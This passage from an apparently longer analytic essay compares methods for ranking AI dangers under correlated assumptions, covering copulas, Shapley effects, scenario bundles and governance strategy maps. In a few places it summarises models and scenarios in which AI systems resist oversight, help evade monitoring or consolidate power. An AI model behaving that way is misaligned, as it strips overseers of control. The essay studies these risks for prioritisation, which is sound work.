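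Applied to the funder's three steps, where each value is still 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, a copula gives results between the two extremes:

| Correlation of the bell curves | How often any two steps agree | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 20.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 36.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.8 moves the result only about 60% of the way from separate draws to whole worldviews. In the second row, the values the model actually uses have a correlation of 0.33, the same as the strongest published correlations in Field's survey of AI experts. Even that weak a correlation raises the risk by nearly two-thirds. So a funder should take modest correlations into account without assuming that everyone belongs to one of two camps.

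A single correlation for each pair of assumptions also doesn't determine how often their extreme values occur together. With bell curves, extreme values coincide less and less reliably the further out one goes, unless the correlation is perfect. Other copulas can have the same rank correlation but make extremes coincide more reliably. The difference is small for most purposes, but it could be large for AI risk, where much of the danger may lie in futures that are extreme in several ways at once, and nobody has a record of such futures to check against.

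### Which assumption matters most?

Correlation makes it harder to tell how much each assumption contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The usual measures are Sobol indices, which divide up the variance (spread) of a model's output. An assumption's first-order index is the average share of the variance that learning its true value would remove. Its total index is the average share that would remain after learning the true values of all the others.

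When inputs are independent, the first-order Sobol index gives an input's effect by itself, the total index adds its interactions with other inputs, and the separate shares for all inputs and interactions add up to 1. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) write in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* that Sobol indices "lose their inherent interpretation" when inputs are dependent.

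For example, suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of Y is then 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

- **First-order index.** Someone who learns X₁ can also predict X₂, whose expected value is 0.8 × X₁. Their best estimate of Y is then 1.8 × X₁, which has a variance of 3.24. The index is 3.24 / 3.6 = 0.9.
- **Total index.** Someone who already knows X₂ is unsure only about the part of X₁ that X₂ doesn't predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The index is 0.36 / 3.6 = 0.1.

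Both inputs have the same indices, so the first-order indices add up to 1.8 and the total indices to 0.2. Each input's total effect appears smaller than its effect alone, although the model contains no interaction.

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, even when inputs are correlated. They are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings fairly among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, records the share of the variance each removes, and averages each input's share over every possible order. Here X₁ removes 0.9 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5, and X₂'s is the same. Iooss and Prieur (2017) derive the general formulas behind all three results in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*.

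First-order and total indices can be more useful to a funder than Shapley effects, even though Shapley effects are tidier. If X₁ and X₂ were research questions, the first-order indices would show that answering either one removes 90% of the uncertainty, and the total indices would show that answering the second as well removes only another 10%. This suggests funding one study and probably not the other. The Shapley effects would show only that the questions deserve equal credit.

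An input can also have a positive Shapley effect when it has no influence on the output. Iooss and Prieur consider a model whose output is X₁, alongside a correlated input X₂ that the model never uses. With a correlation of 0.8, X₂ still gets a Shapley effect of 0.32. In a model of AI risk, state competence could get nearly a third of the total Shapley effect without being used, just because people who worry about alignment also distrust governments. The total index of X₂ is zero, which shows that X₂ adds nothing once X₁ is known. An analyst should therefore report the total index as well, particularly if anyone might read the results as advice about what to change.

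A funder comparing dangers usually cares more about whether the ranking changes than about how much a result varies. Il Idrissi and colleagues developed "target" Shapley effects for a similar purpose. These divide up the uncertainty about whether the output crosses a threshold, such as the water level at which a river overtops its dyke. They use a flood model and a model of COVID-19 as examples, but the threshold could also be the point where misalignment ranks above misuse.

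### What current AI models do

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model runs thousands of simulations of how quickly AI could automate AI research, drawing its uncertain inputs at random for each one. The project specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Some inputs also affect progress both before and after AI can do all the coding, which links early and late progress without a specified correlation.

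As a result, short timelines tend to go with fast takeoff in the model. A self-reinforcing speed-up at least as strong as the central case of the project's earlier model occurred in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027. An analyst who sampled the date and the speed of takeoff independently would miss this correlation.

The link may be wrong, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, doubted it when the model came out. If AGI takes longer to arrive, developers will have far more computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast and reverse the sign of the correlation.

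*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a revised version that estimates the date of full coding automation in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the estimates. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident.

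This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the three methods feed into the same model of computing power, labour and research, and in each case the same person guessed the inputs. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. If one mistaken belief about the pace of progress shaped all three sets of guesses, the methods would agree even though they were all wrong.

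Another forecaster on the project changed one assumption while keeping it correlated with the others. This forecaster thought the model was too confident about when automation would arrive. They gave whole simulations more or less weight until the distribution of dates matched their own view, rather than altering the dates within each simulation. Each simulation kept its own combination of inputs, so changing the likely date also changed the forecast for takeoff speed. A funder who disagrees with a model about one assumption could use the same technique to see what else should change.

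METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. It samples nearly all of its inputs independently, and its sensitivity test varies one parameter at a time while the others follow their usual distributions. The two parameters that matter most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much improvement it takes to automate more of AI research. METR concludes that both would have to be high to push near-complete automation beyond 2036.

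How likely it is that both parameters are high enough depends on their correlation, which the model sets to zero. If each had a one-in-four chance, both would be high enough one time in 16 if they were independent, but one time in four if they always rose together. They might well be linked, since both would be high if AI research were harder than it looks. METR's simplification makes the model much easier to understand, but it probably makes late dates look too unlikely.

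In 2026, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open AI models, published a model of whether people will keep control as AI does more of the work of building AI. The model divides that work between cooperative systems and uncooperative ones, which resist oversight and pass that tendency on to their successors. With the model's central estimates, the uncooperative systems' share of the work settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk.

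Many of the links in this model are equations. Uncooperative AI helps evade monitoring, worse monitoring lets more of it survive, and the survivors do more evading. Simulated futures in which one thing goes wrong therefore tend to go wrong in other ways too. EleutherAI also specifies when an action should change two parameters together, which a correlation alone can't describe. Testing greater investment in monitoring means raising the rate at which monitoring improves and lowering the relative advantage of evasion, so that their product stays the same.

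None of these models includes the links between takeoff speed, state competence and misuse, which matter most for comparing dangers. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. EleutherAI's model holds policy fixed and measures time by the growth of automation, so a faster takeoff runs through the same events in fewer months. The speed can't worsen the government response, because the model doesn't include one. Froolow's model covers only loss of control. A funder who wants to know how these factors go together has to supply the links.

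### Where the numbers come from

Almost every link between assumptions would have to come from someone's judgement. Perrier notes that there is little data on AI's effects for fitting distributions, and correlations need more data than single distributions do. EleutherAI says that several of its most important inputs rest on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments.

The number of correlations that people must judge grows quickly with the number of assumptions. Four assumptions have six pairs, METR's eight parameters have 28, and the original AI Futures Model's 33 have 528. The correlations must also be consistent with each other. If alignment difficulty and misuse potential each have a correlation of 0.9 with takeoff speed, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. People who estimate the pairs one by one can easily produce inconsistent numbers, which software will then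 reject or adjust without warning.

Few people intuitively understand what a correlation of 0.4 means, so it is better to ask conditional questions, such as how well governments would cope if takeoff lasted six months or ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did something similar when it forecast the same harms under slow and rapid AI progress.

An analyst can also reduce the number of judgements by modelling a common cause. The model draws one background value, such as how quickly the world tends to change, and each of the four assumptions depends on it. This takes four judgements instead of the six needed to set each correlation separately. It also makes the reason for the correlation explicit, so other people can disagree with it. But a single background value produces a rather rigid pattern, which doesn't easily fit the views of someone like Nora Belrose, who worries about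 concentrated power much more than about misalignment or misuse.

Sometimes a funder needs only a rough estimate of how correlated the assumptions are. In the earlier example with three equally likely bundles, misuse ranked first when the funder drew each assumption separately, but misalignment ranked first when the funder drew whole bundles. If the funder mixes the two methods, misalignment ranks first once whole bundles make up about 58% of the draws. The funder then only has to judge whether the assumptions are more correlated than that mix implies.

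## How are coherent bundles built, and what do they leave out?

A funder who wants to draw whole bundles at random first needs a list of them. Four yes-or-no assumptions give 16 combinations, and most people would call some of those incoherent. Someone has to choose which ones to keep, and that choice can determine which danger ranks first before anyone runs a model.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a set of AI scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). It explains separately how it chose them, so outsiders can check its decisions.

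### From 25 parameters to five stories

In August 2024, the Centre for Future Generations began by listing features of the world that could change major decisions about AI, such as where billions in investment should go. It reports 25 of these "parameters", though its published lists contain only 22. It kept nine. It dropped some as too far "upstream" (they matter mainly through their effects on other things) and others as too far "downstream" (they mostly follow from other things). A global recession was upstream because it would matter mainly by cutting developers' funding. Job losses were downstream because they depend largely on how well AI can work by itself.

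| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools can prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
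| Narrow US lead over China | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win the AI race |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries, including the US and China, and the EU accept binding limits on advanced AI |

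Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Nobody can judge 512 futures one by one, so the staff looked at pairs and triplets of answers. If they found a pair or triplet inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, they discarded every future that contained it. They describe four such exclusions:

- **A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no international agreement.** An American company that is a year ahead of all its competitors is also a year ahead of China's best, so the lead isn't narrow.
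- **An escalating US–China race without automated AI research.** Governments would probably not make AI a top security priority without the rapid gains that automated research could bring.
- **Unsolved alignment without automated AI research.** AI would be less likely to become capable enough for misalignment to matter much.
- **Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** The staff did not consider this unlikely, but thought that futures with misuse were more relevant to policy.

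Applied strictly, these four exclusions leave 210 combinations. The staff grouped what remained into about ten storylines, merging futures whose differences would not affect a policymaker's decisions. They also consulted 20 outside experts, none with direct ties to industry, and changed the stories in response. For example, in early drafts of the arms-race story, the competition led to open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the final version has both endings.

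The five published scenarios are The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Three of the ten endings closely match the dangers compared here. In "Decentralised Mayhem" (The Plateau), outsiders remove the safeguards from a capable open model and cyberattacks multiply. In "Silicon Blackmail" (Big AI), a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. In "Loss of Control" (Take-off), AI systems try to consolidate power.

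### What those choices do to a ranking

The Centre for Future Generations chose its nine parameters to be as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something new to the scenarios. This is sensible if the aim is variety, but a ranking of dangers depends heavily on causes that several assumptions share, and choosing independent parameters tends to remove those causes. For example, the Centre listed a "discontinuous take-off", from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but cut it as upstream because it would mostly make misalignment more likely. Takeoff speed also affects state competence and power concentration, and without it no parameter on the list links these effects.

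Özcan and colleagues bring speed back later, when they arrange the five finished scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They have no separate parameter for state competence. The closest is the one for an international agreement, which could exist even among governments that are bad at enforcing it.

The nine parameters are not really independent either. According to the Centre's own notes, open-weight models would greatly increase the chance of large-scale misuse, misuse could affect the chance of an arms race or a treaty, and an arms race could lead developers to neglect safety. The stories can include these links, but sampling each parameter separately would lose them.

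Discarding futures as irrelevant can substantially change a ranking. In the full set of 512, alignment is unsolved in half of the futures and the guardrails fail in half. In the 210 left after the four exclusions, alignment is unsolved in 40% and the guardrails fail in 67%, if "no large-scale misuse" means that the guardrails hold. A funder who counted only those 210 would conclude that misuse was the more common problem, but most of that difference comes from what the staff thought policymakers needed to read about.

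The exclusions also create correlations. Unsolved alignment and automated AI research were uncorrelated in the original 512 futures, but they have a correlation of 0.41 among the 210. That is higher than any coefficient in Field's appendix. The correlation exists because the staff set aside the futures in which alignment is unsolved but AI research is not automated. It was not measured in the world or in people's opinions.

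Leaving out futures where open-weight models do little harm matters most for power concentration, because sharing powerful models widely, as Nora Belrose favours, is one possible defence against it. If every future with powerful open models also has large-scale misuse, that defence always looks harmful. The published scenarios partly correct this. In "A Bright Winter", the other ending of The Plateau, open models spread widely, cybercrime rises but stays manageable, and nobody uses AI to create a new bioweapon. But the companies in that story release only older or smaller models, so it doesn't show what would happen if the most capable models were open and the harm stayed limited.

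Finally, the Centre considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility rather than about which was most likely. Readers who have to set priorities will supply their own weights, perhaps without noticing. Many will treat the five as equally likely because they get similar amounts of space. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the same complaint about the emissions scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future* (Morgan, 2010).

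Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to update, because readers have no number to change when new evidence arrives. For example, The Plateau has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. A funder who had given that scenario a 20% chance could now move most of that probability to the other four.

### Scoring how well the assumptions fit

The Centre's staff judged coherence by discussing it. Cross-impact balance analysis makes the same kind of judgement by calculation. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced the method in 2006 and describes it fully in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*. In *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, his institute, ZIRIUS at the University of Stuttgart, recommends such methods for subjects where people understand the connections only qualitatively but there are too many to work through in one's head. AI risk fits that description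 well.

Analysts list the assumptions and the values each can take. According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, they score how strongly each value promotes or inhibits every value of the other assumptions, using published research, experts or their own informed estimates. To test a combination of one value per assumption, they add up the scores that the chosen values give to each possible value. The combination is consistent if each chosen value totals at least as high as the other values of the same assumption.

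The scores below are invented. A positive score means the row makes the column's value more likely, and a negative score means the row makes the opposite value more likely by the same amount.

| If this is true | Hard alignment | Fast takeoff | Weak states | High misuse potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | – | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Easy alignment | – | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fast takeoff | 0 | – | +2 | +1 |
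| Slow takeoff | 0 | – | −2 | −1 |
| Weak states | 0 | +1 | – | +2 |
| Capable states | 0 | −1 | – | −2 |
| High misuse potential | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Low misuse potential | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Most of the scores follow the earlier arguments about how the four assumptions affect each other.

The earlier bundle "Fast with capable states" also assumes easy alignment and low misuse potential. Fast takeoff gives weak states 2 points, and nothing else in the bundle affects the total. Weak states therefore score 2 and capable states −2, so the bundle is inconsistent.

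Only four of the 16 combinations pass. Two have fast takeoff, weak states and high misuse potential, and the other two have slow takeoff, capable states and low misuse potential. Alignment can be hard or easy in either case, because nothing in the table affects how hard it is. In the earlier invented model of the three dangers, misuse ranks first in three of these four bundles and misalignment in one. Power concentration never ranks first, because the only combination that put it first was "Fast with capable states", which does not pass.

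Now suppose the analyst changes only the score for the effect of fast takeoff on weak states, from +2 to −1, because rapid progress might instead alarm governments into acting. Four combinations pass again, but "Fast with capable states" has replaced "Hard and fast". Misuse still ranks first in three bundles, but in the fourth the top risk is now power concentration instead of misalignment.

The real method has the same weakness, although a larger matrix may depend less on any one score. *CIB Analysis*, an online tutorial, reports that only 10 of 486 combinations are consistent in a teaching example about an imaginary country. When so few combinations pass, a small error in the scores could remove a future that matters. An inconsistent combination also isn't necessarily improbable, since the world can spend years in an unstable one, such as a fast takeoff that governments have only begun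 to notice.

The method is good at exposing disagreements. Two people who reject each other's bundles can compare their tables and find the score they disagree on. The method can also highlight what other models omit. When climate researchers applied it to two sets of global scenarios, it revealed patterns that were hard to see in models without social factors such as the quality of government.

### Starting from a plan that fails

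With both methods so far, analysts build the bundles first and then work out what they mean for a decision. In scenario discovery, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls running the analysis "backward". Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define such a scenario as a set of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

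Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described a widely used version in 2010, and Bryant also wrote software for it, which he presents in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*. The steps are:

1. Choose a plan and decide what would count as failure.
2. Run a model thousands of times, varying all the uncertain assumptions at once.
3. Have an algorithm search for simple conditions, such as "takeoff under a year and hard alignment", that contain many failures and few successes.
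4. Choose among the candidates by their *coverage* (the share of all failures that meet the conditions), their *density* (the share of cases meeting the conditions that are failures) and how easy they are to understand.

The invented model from earlier has only 16 corners, so we can do this by hand. Suppose the plan is to make misuse the top priority, and it fails in the five corners where another danger ranks first. The condition "hard alignment and fast takeoff" contains four corners, all of them failures, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 80%. The condition "fast takeoff" contains eight corners, including all five failures, so its coverage is 100% but its density is only 63%.

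State competence and misuse potential don't appear in either condition, so the funder's discussion of when to abandon the plan can focus on alignment and takeoff speed. The bundles are also simpler than the Centre's stories because they specify only what matters to the decision.

However, the method depends entirely on the model. If the invented model had no formula for power concentration, "hard alignment and fast takeoff" would have a coverage of 100%, and the results would give no sign that a danger was missing. Readers can also mistake density for probability, but density depends on how often the analyst tried each combination, and analysts often sample evenly because they don't know what is likely. Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery*, a guide to the method, lists uses in climate adaptation, climate mitigation and water management, which have established simulation models. No comparable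 model covers takeoff speed, state competence and misuse together.

### Starting from what people believe

A funder could also build bundles from a survey that covers all four assumptions. An algorithm could group respondents who gave similar answers, and each group's average answers would become a bundle. An analyst then wouldn't have to decide which combinations are coherent. If many thoughtful people expect alignment to be hard and takeoff to be slow, that combination would become a bundle even if the analyst couldn't make sense of it.

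Field's two clusters don't provide such bundles, because they group beliefs rather than respondents. Even if a survey did group respondents, a group's average might describe none of its members. If half of a group expects takeoff to last one year and the other half expects nine, the average is five years, which no member forecast. The groups' sizes also aren't reliable probabilities, because they partly reflect who received the survey and who answered it.

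Bundles of this kind are most useful for checking the others. If a set of scenarios omits a view held by a tenth of experts, it needs either another scenario or a good reason for the omission.

### Good stories seem likelier than they are

Most scenarios are told as stories, and people misjudge the probability of stories. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and its average was 0.47%.

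The second answer should not be higher, because an invasion followed by a suspension is only one way a suspension could happen. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a plausible cause, which made the suspension easier to believe.

AI scenarios contain many such causes. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a huge training run succeeds, a rival matches the result four months later, the rival releases its model's weights, outsiders break the safeguards, and few people heed the warnings. If each step had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, all five would have a 33% chance of happening. The story continues for another year and a half after these steps.

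Morgan draws on a 2008 paper with David Keith about projections of energy use and emissions, in which they argue that detailed storylines make people overconfident and lead them to underestimate the range of possible futures. Added detail makes a story seem more probable and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to think of. Someone who has read "Decentralised Mayhem" may worry about open-weight models and forget that criminals could steal a closed one. The detail may not even be useful. Morgan says almost nobody used most of what was in the IPCC's emissions storylines, since climate modellers mainly needed plausible paths for emissions.

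Some supporters of scenarios treat this persuasive power as an advantage. Morgan was troubled to find one recommending scenarios as a way to make people expect an event and accept a forecast. A charity raising money to address the risk it favors could use a vivid story in the same way.

One defence of the stories is that they are usually meant as examples of what could happen. The relevant probability is then that of the general type of future, which is much more likely than any one version of it. Morgan makes the similar mathematical point that a single path through a continuous range of possible futures has a probability of zero, while a range of futures can have a positive probability. The Centre's yes-or-no parameters define such ranges, so a funder could assign probabilities to the combinations behind the stories and treat the fictional companies and dates as illustration.

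The way a question is asked also affects how often people make the mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students thought that men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack were more common than men who had had a heart attack. Among other students, who estimated numbers out of 100 men, starting with how many were over 55, only 11% made the error. A funder could likewise ask forecasters to imagine 100 futures, estimate how many have a fast takeoff, and then estimate how many of those also have a bad government response.

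Morgan suggests avoiding stories in some cases. In "bounding analysis", people list everything that could make a quantity high and everything that could make it low, then estimate the two extremes. This guards against false confidence but does little to help rank risks. In the invented model, the bounds are 0.05% to 24.2% for misalignment, 1.2% to 19.2% for misuse and 0.1% to 4.4% for power concentration. These ranges overlap so much that any of the three could rank first.

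### Views that fit no bundle

Five scenarios can represent only a few of the ways people combine their beliefs. Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016), in *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, find that in most climate and energy studies with a handful of scenarios, authors and users consider only some of the uncertainties. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change using multidimensional scenario* adds that it can be hard to tell whether a set of scenarios covers the possible outcomes well.

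The people whom coherent bundles leave out often hold mixed views. Daniel Filan describes a gradual route to human irrelevance, which combines slow change with a loss of control, but the Centre puts its "Loss of Control" ending in Take-off, its scenario of rapid self-improvement. Alex Turner fears an AI takeover on human orders, which is partly about misuse and partly about power concentration, so his concern would be split between two stories.

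The limit of five or ten exists because readers can't keep dozens of futures in mind. Calculations don't need that limit, so a funder could run them on all 210 surviving combinations, or all 512, and use a few stories only to explain the results. That would keep the mixed views in the ranking even if none of them got a story.

### Whose idea of coherence?

Every method here except clustering relies on somebody's theory of how the world works, and that theory is often part of what is in dispute. For example, the Centre set aside futures in which alignment is unsolved and AI research is not automated, because it thought AI would be less likely to become dangerous in them. Someone who agrees with Adam Gleave that AI could take over without superintelligence would keep those futures, so misalignment would appear in more of the futures they considered.

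The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that judgements of plausibility vary, and it hoped its outside experts would catch blind spots. The experts had varied backgrounds, but some came from the AI Futures Project, Forethought and 80,000 Hours, whose ideas already shape much of this debate. The experts' judgements of what is coherent may therefore not be independent.

Every procedure for building bundles relies on some theory, since even survey designers have to decide what to ask. But people who hold a worldview can check the bundle meant to represent it. For example, a sceptic might point out that nobody believes the sceptical bundle, a mistake its builders might never have noticed.

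### Putting odds on stories

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to keep detailed stories and still estimate probabilities. They start from the problem that nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on an exercise for American insurers under a federal terrorism insurance programme. Insurers estimate what they would have to pay if a radioactive car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like this has ever happened, but the scenario is specific enough to price. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a terrorist who makes a nerve agent with help from an AI model and attacks the New York subway.

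In each round, one group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with what is known about real disasters, publish the result and commission another account.

The expected yearly loss from each kind of disaster is its expected frequency multiplied by its average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the underwriters expect one such disaster every 200 years, with an average loss of $400 billion. The expected loss is then $2 billion a year. An analyst who studies only past events, but has a 30% chance of thinking of this disaster anyway, will on average miss 70% of that, or $1.4 billion a year.

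Separating the writers from the underwriters is the most attractive part of the proposal, because writers who are carried away by their own story don't get to decide how likely it is. But the underwriters still have to read the story, and Carpenter and colleagues want it to be "thick" with causal detail, which is what misled the forecasters in Istanbul. The detail is likely to help the underwriters estimate the damage but make it harder for them to judge the probability. In the part of the model that deals with exaggerated fears, the paper *assumes* that the underwriters' errors about probability shrink as the imagined calamity grows. It would be safer to have one group of underwriters estimate the chance of the general type of disaster from a one-sentence description, and another estimate the damage from the full story.

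*Dark Speculation* proposes this process but does not test it. Its model treats catastrophes as independent, though Carpenter and colleagues recognise that real ones can be correlated and trigger each other. Expected losses would still add up correctly if the underwriters got each frequency right. But the model's estimate of the chance of several disasters in the same few years would be too low, and a fast takeoff could make the real chance much higher.

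Insurers' methods would also suit some dangers better than others. An underwriter can estimate the medical costs of an attack on a subway and the business lost while it is closed, but has no similar basis for pricing an irreversible coup or a permanent loss of human control. A funder who ranked the dangers by these estimates would probably put misuse first, partly because its damage is the easiest to express in dollars.

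## Do bundles change which risk or strategy comes first?

In the invented model, the ranking of the three dangers changed from one bundle to the next, but anyone can choose numbers that produce this result. Analysts have also compared real strategies across several assumptions at once, and rival experts have each published a whole worldview and the policies they think follow from it. Most of this work ranks strategies, which is not quite the same as ranking dangers, because a strategy that reduces one danger can make another worse.

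### Three strategies on one map

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three plans for governing AI that could fully replace a human remote worker. Under "cooperative development", national and international rules give trustworthy developers a head start, which they use to build and spread defences before dangerous systems become common. Under "strategic advantage", the United States or a small group of allies effectively nationalises its AI companies, races to build aligned AI first and uses its lead to contain everyone else's AI. Under a "global moratorium", governments jointly slow or halt development of the most advanced AI, mainly by controlling computing power, until safety research catches up.

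The comparison has two axes. One is alignment difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10. Current training methods are enough at levels 1 to 3, techniques that are still experimental would work at 4 to 7, and levels 8 to 10 need a fundamentally new approach or have no solution at all. The other axis is how long it takes for such AI to arrive. In outline, these strategies come first:

| Alignment | Extremely short timelines (2027) | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
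|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Possibly moratorium | Advantage | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Moderate (4–7) | Possibly moratorium | Advantage or moratorium | Cooperation or advantage | Cooperation |
| Very hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperation |

Martin and colleagues call further progress a "suicide race" if alignment is very hard and AI is coming soon, because the AI will turn on people no matter who builds it. If AI is more than 20 years away, researchers might still find a safer kind, so cooperation comes first even if alignment looks nearly impossible today. If alignment is easy but timelines are short, the main worry is that misuse will spread faster than defences, and a single dominant power could contain that misuse. If timelines are extremely short, a pause might be best even if alignment is easy, because the world would have so little time to adapt.

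Misalignment is therefore the main risk in the bottom row, and misuse matters most at the top left. Power concentration appears mainly as a drawback of strategic advantage, which puts enormous power in one project that somebody could corrupt.

Two more assumptions change along with the axes. Martin and colleagues expect longer timelines to go with a slower takeoff. They also expect the balance between attack and defence, which is similar to misuse potential, to favour attackers more if alignment is hard or timelines are short. Defences have to spread through a whole society, whereas one attacker only needs the technology to work. So moving one column to the left changes three assumptions.

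### Testing the map both ways

Martin and colleagues did not compare their map with a one-at-a-time analysis, and neither did those who wrote the worldviews discussed below. But the map covers every combination of its two axes, so a reader can run both tests on it.

Suppose the baseline is easy alignment and a 25-year timeline, where cooperation comes first. If only alignment difficulty changes, cooperation still comes first, even when alignment is as hard as possible. If only the timeline changes, to four years, strategic advantage comes first. If both change, the moratorium comes first. An analyst who changed one assumption at a time would miss that last result and conclude that alignment difficulty was irrelevant.

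A different baseline changes which assumption seems to matter more. If alignment is very hard and the timeline is four years, the moratorium comes first, and it still does if the timeline doubles to eight years. Making alignment easier instead puts strategic advantage first. Two careful analysts could therefore use the same map and disagree about which assumption needs more research, just because they started from different baselines.

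Alignment difficulty and timelines interact, since alignment difficulty determines whether to race or stop if AI is a few years away but makes no difference if it is decades away. A correlation between the two would change only how likely each cell is, and the map doesn't include probabilities. The cells are three analysts' judgements, so the exercise shows how the analysts think but can't confirm that they are right.

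Correlation matters more for the assumptions that vary with the axes, and at least two of those links are open to question. Martin and colleagues expect longer timelines to go with slower takeoff because a longer route from today's AI implies more gradual progress. But that argument is about progress up to human-level AI, and takeoff as defined here happens afterwards. Kokotajlo's point about computing power suggests that a late takeoff could be extremely fast. In that case the right-hand column would be less favorable to cooperation, which works best when progress is gradual.

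The second link is that hard alignment would favor attackers, because defenders could not rely on their own AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument supports the opposite link, since alignment techniques also give attackers a more obedient tool. The map has no separate axis for either assumption, so a reader who rejects one of these links can't remove it from the map.

State competence hardly varies. The map assumes that good-faith dealings with China are possible, that countries could coordinate to slow AI down, and that regulators could make companies test their systems properly. Someone who doubts all three would have less faith in cooperation and the moratorium in every cell.

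The map also assumes that the strategies are roughly equally attractive before anyone considers alignment or timelines, which Martin and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They think cooperation would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and the moratorium the hardest.

### If nobody knows which cell we are in

One reader objected that each cell treats alignment difficulty and timelines as known. The reader thought even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because misalignment could do far more damage than an unnecessary pause.

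Suppose, using invented numbers, that timelines are short and that racing for strategic advantage would lose 5 points of value if alignment is easy and 90 if it is very hard. A moratorium would lose 10 and 30 points in the same two cases. A funder who is 90% sure that alignment is easy would find strategic advantage in the most likely cell of the map. But the expected loss is 13.5 points from racing and 12 from the moratorium. The moratorium is better whenever the chance of very hard alignment is above about 8%.

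One of the map's authors replied that the moratorium might fail. If it only half succeeded, careful developers would lose their lead, and somebody else could then build misaligned AI before anyone had defences against it. Suppose half of all attempts fail, and a failed attempt loses 20 points if alignment is easy and 95 if it is very hard. Attempting a moratorium is then better than racing only if the chance of very hard alignment is above about 27%.

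The author conceded that the map shows the best strategy only for someone certain which cell they are in, and that a model with full probability distributions would probably favour a moratorium more, especially if it gave substantial weight to short timelines or hard alignment. A funder therefore can't choose a strategy under uncertainty by finding the most likely cell or by counting the cells where each strategy is best.

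### Two complete worldviews

In April 2025, two groups published accounts of AI's future that differ on much more than two assumptions. One account, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which companies automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes the scenario's central plot as a US–China arms race, with corporate espionage and a weapons build-up. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

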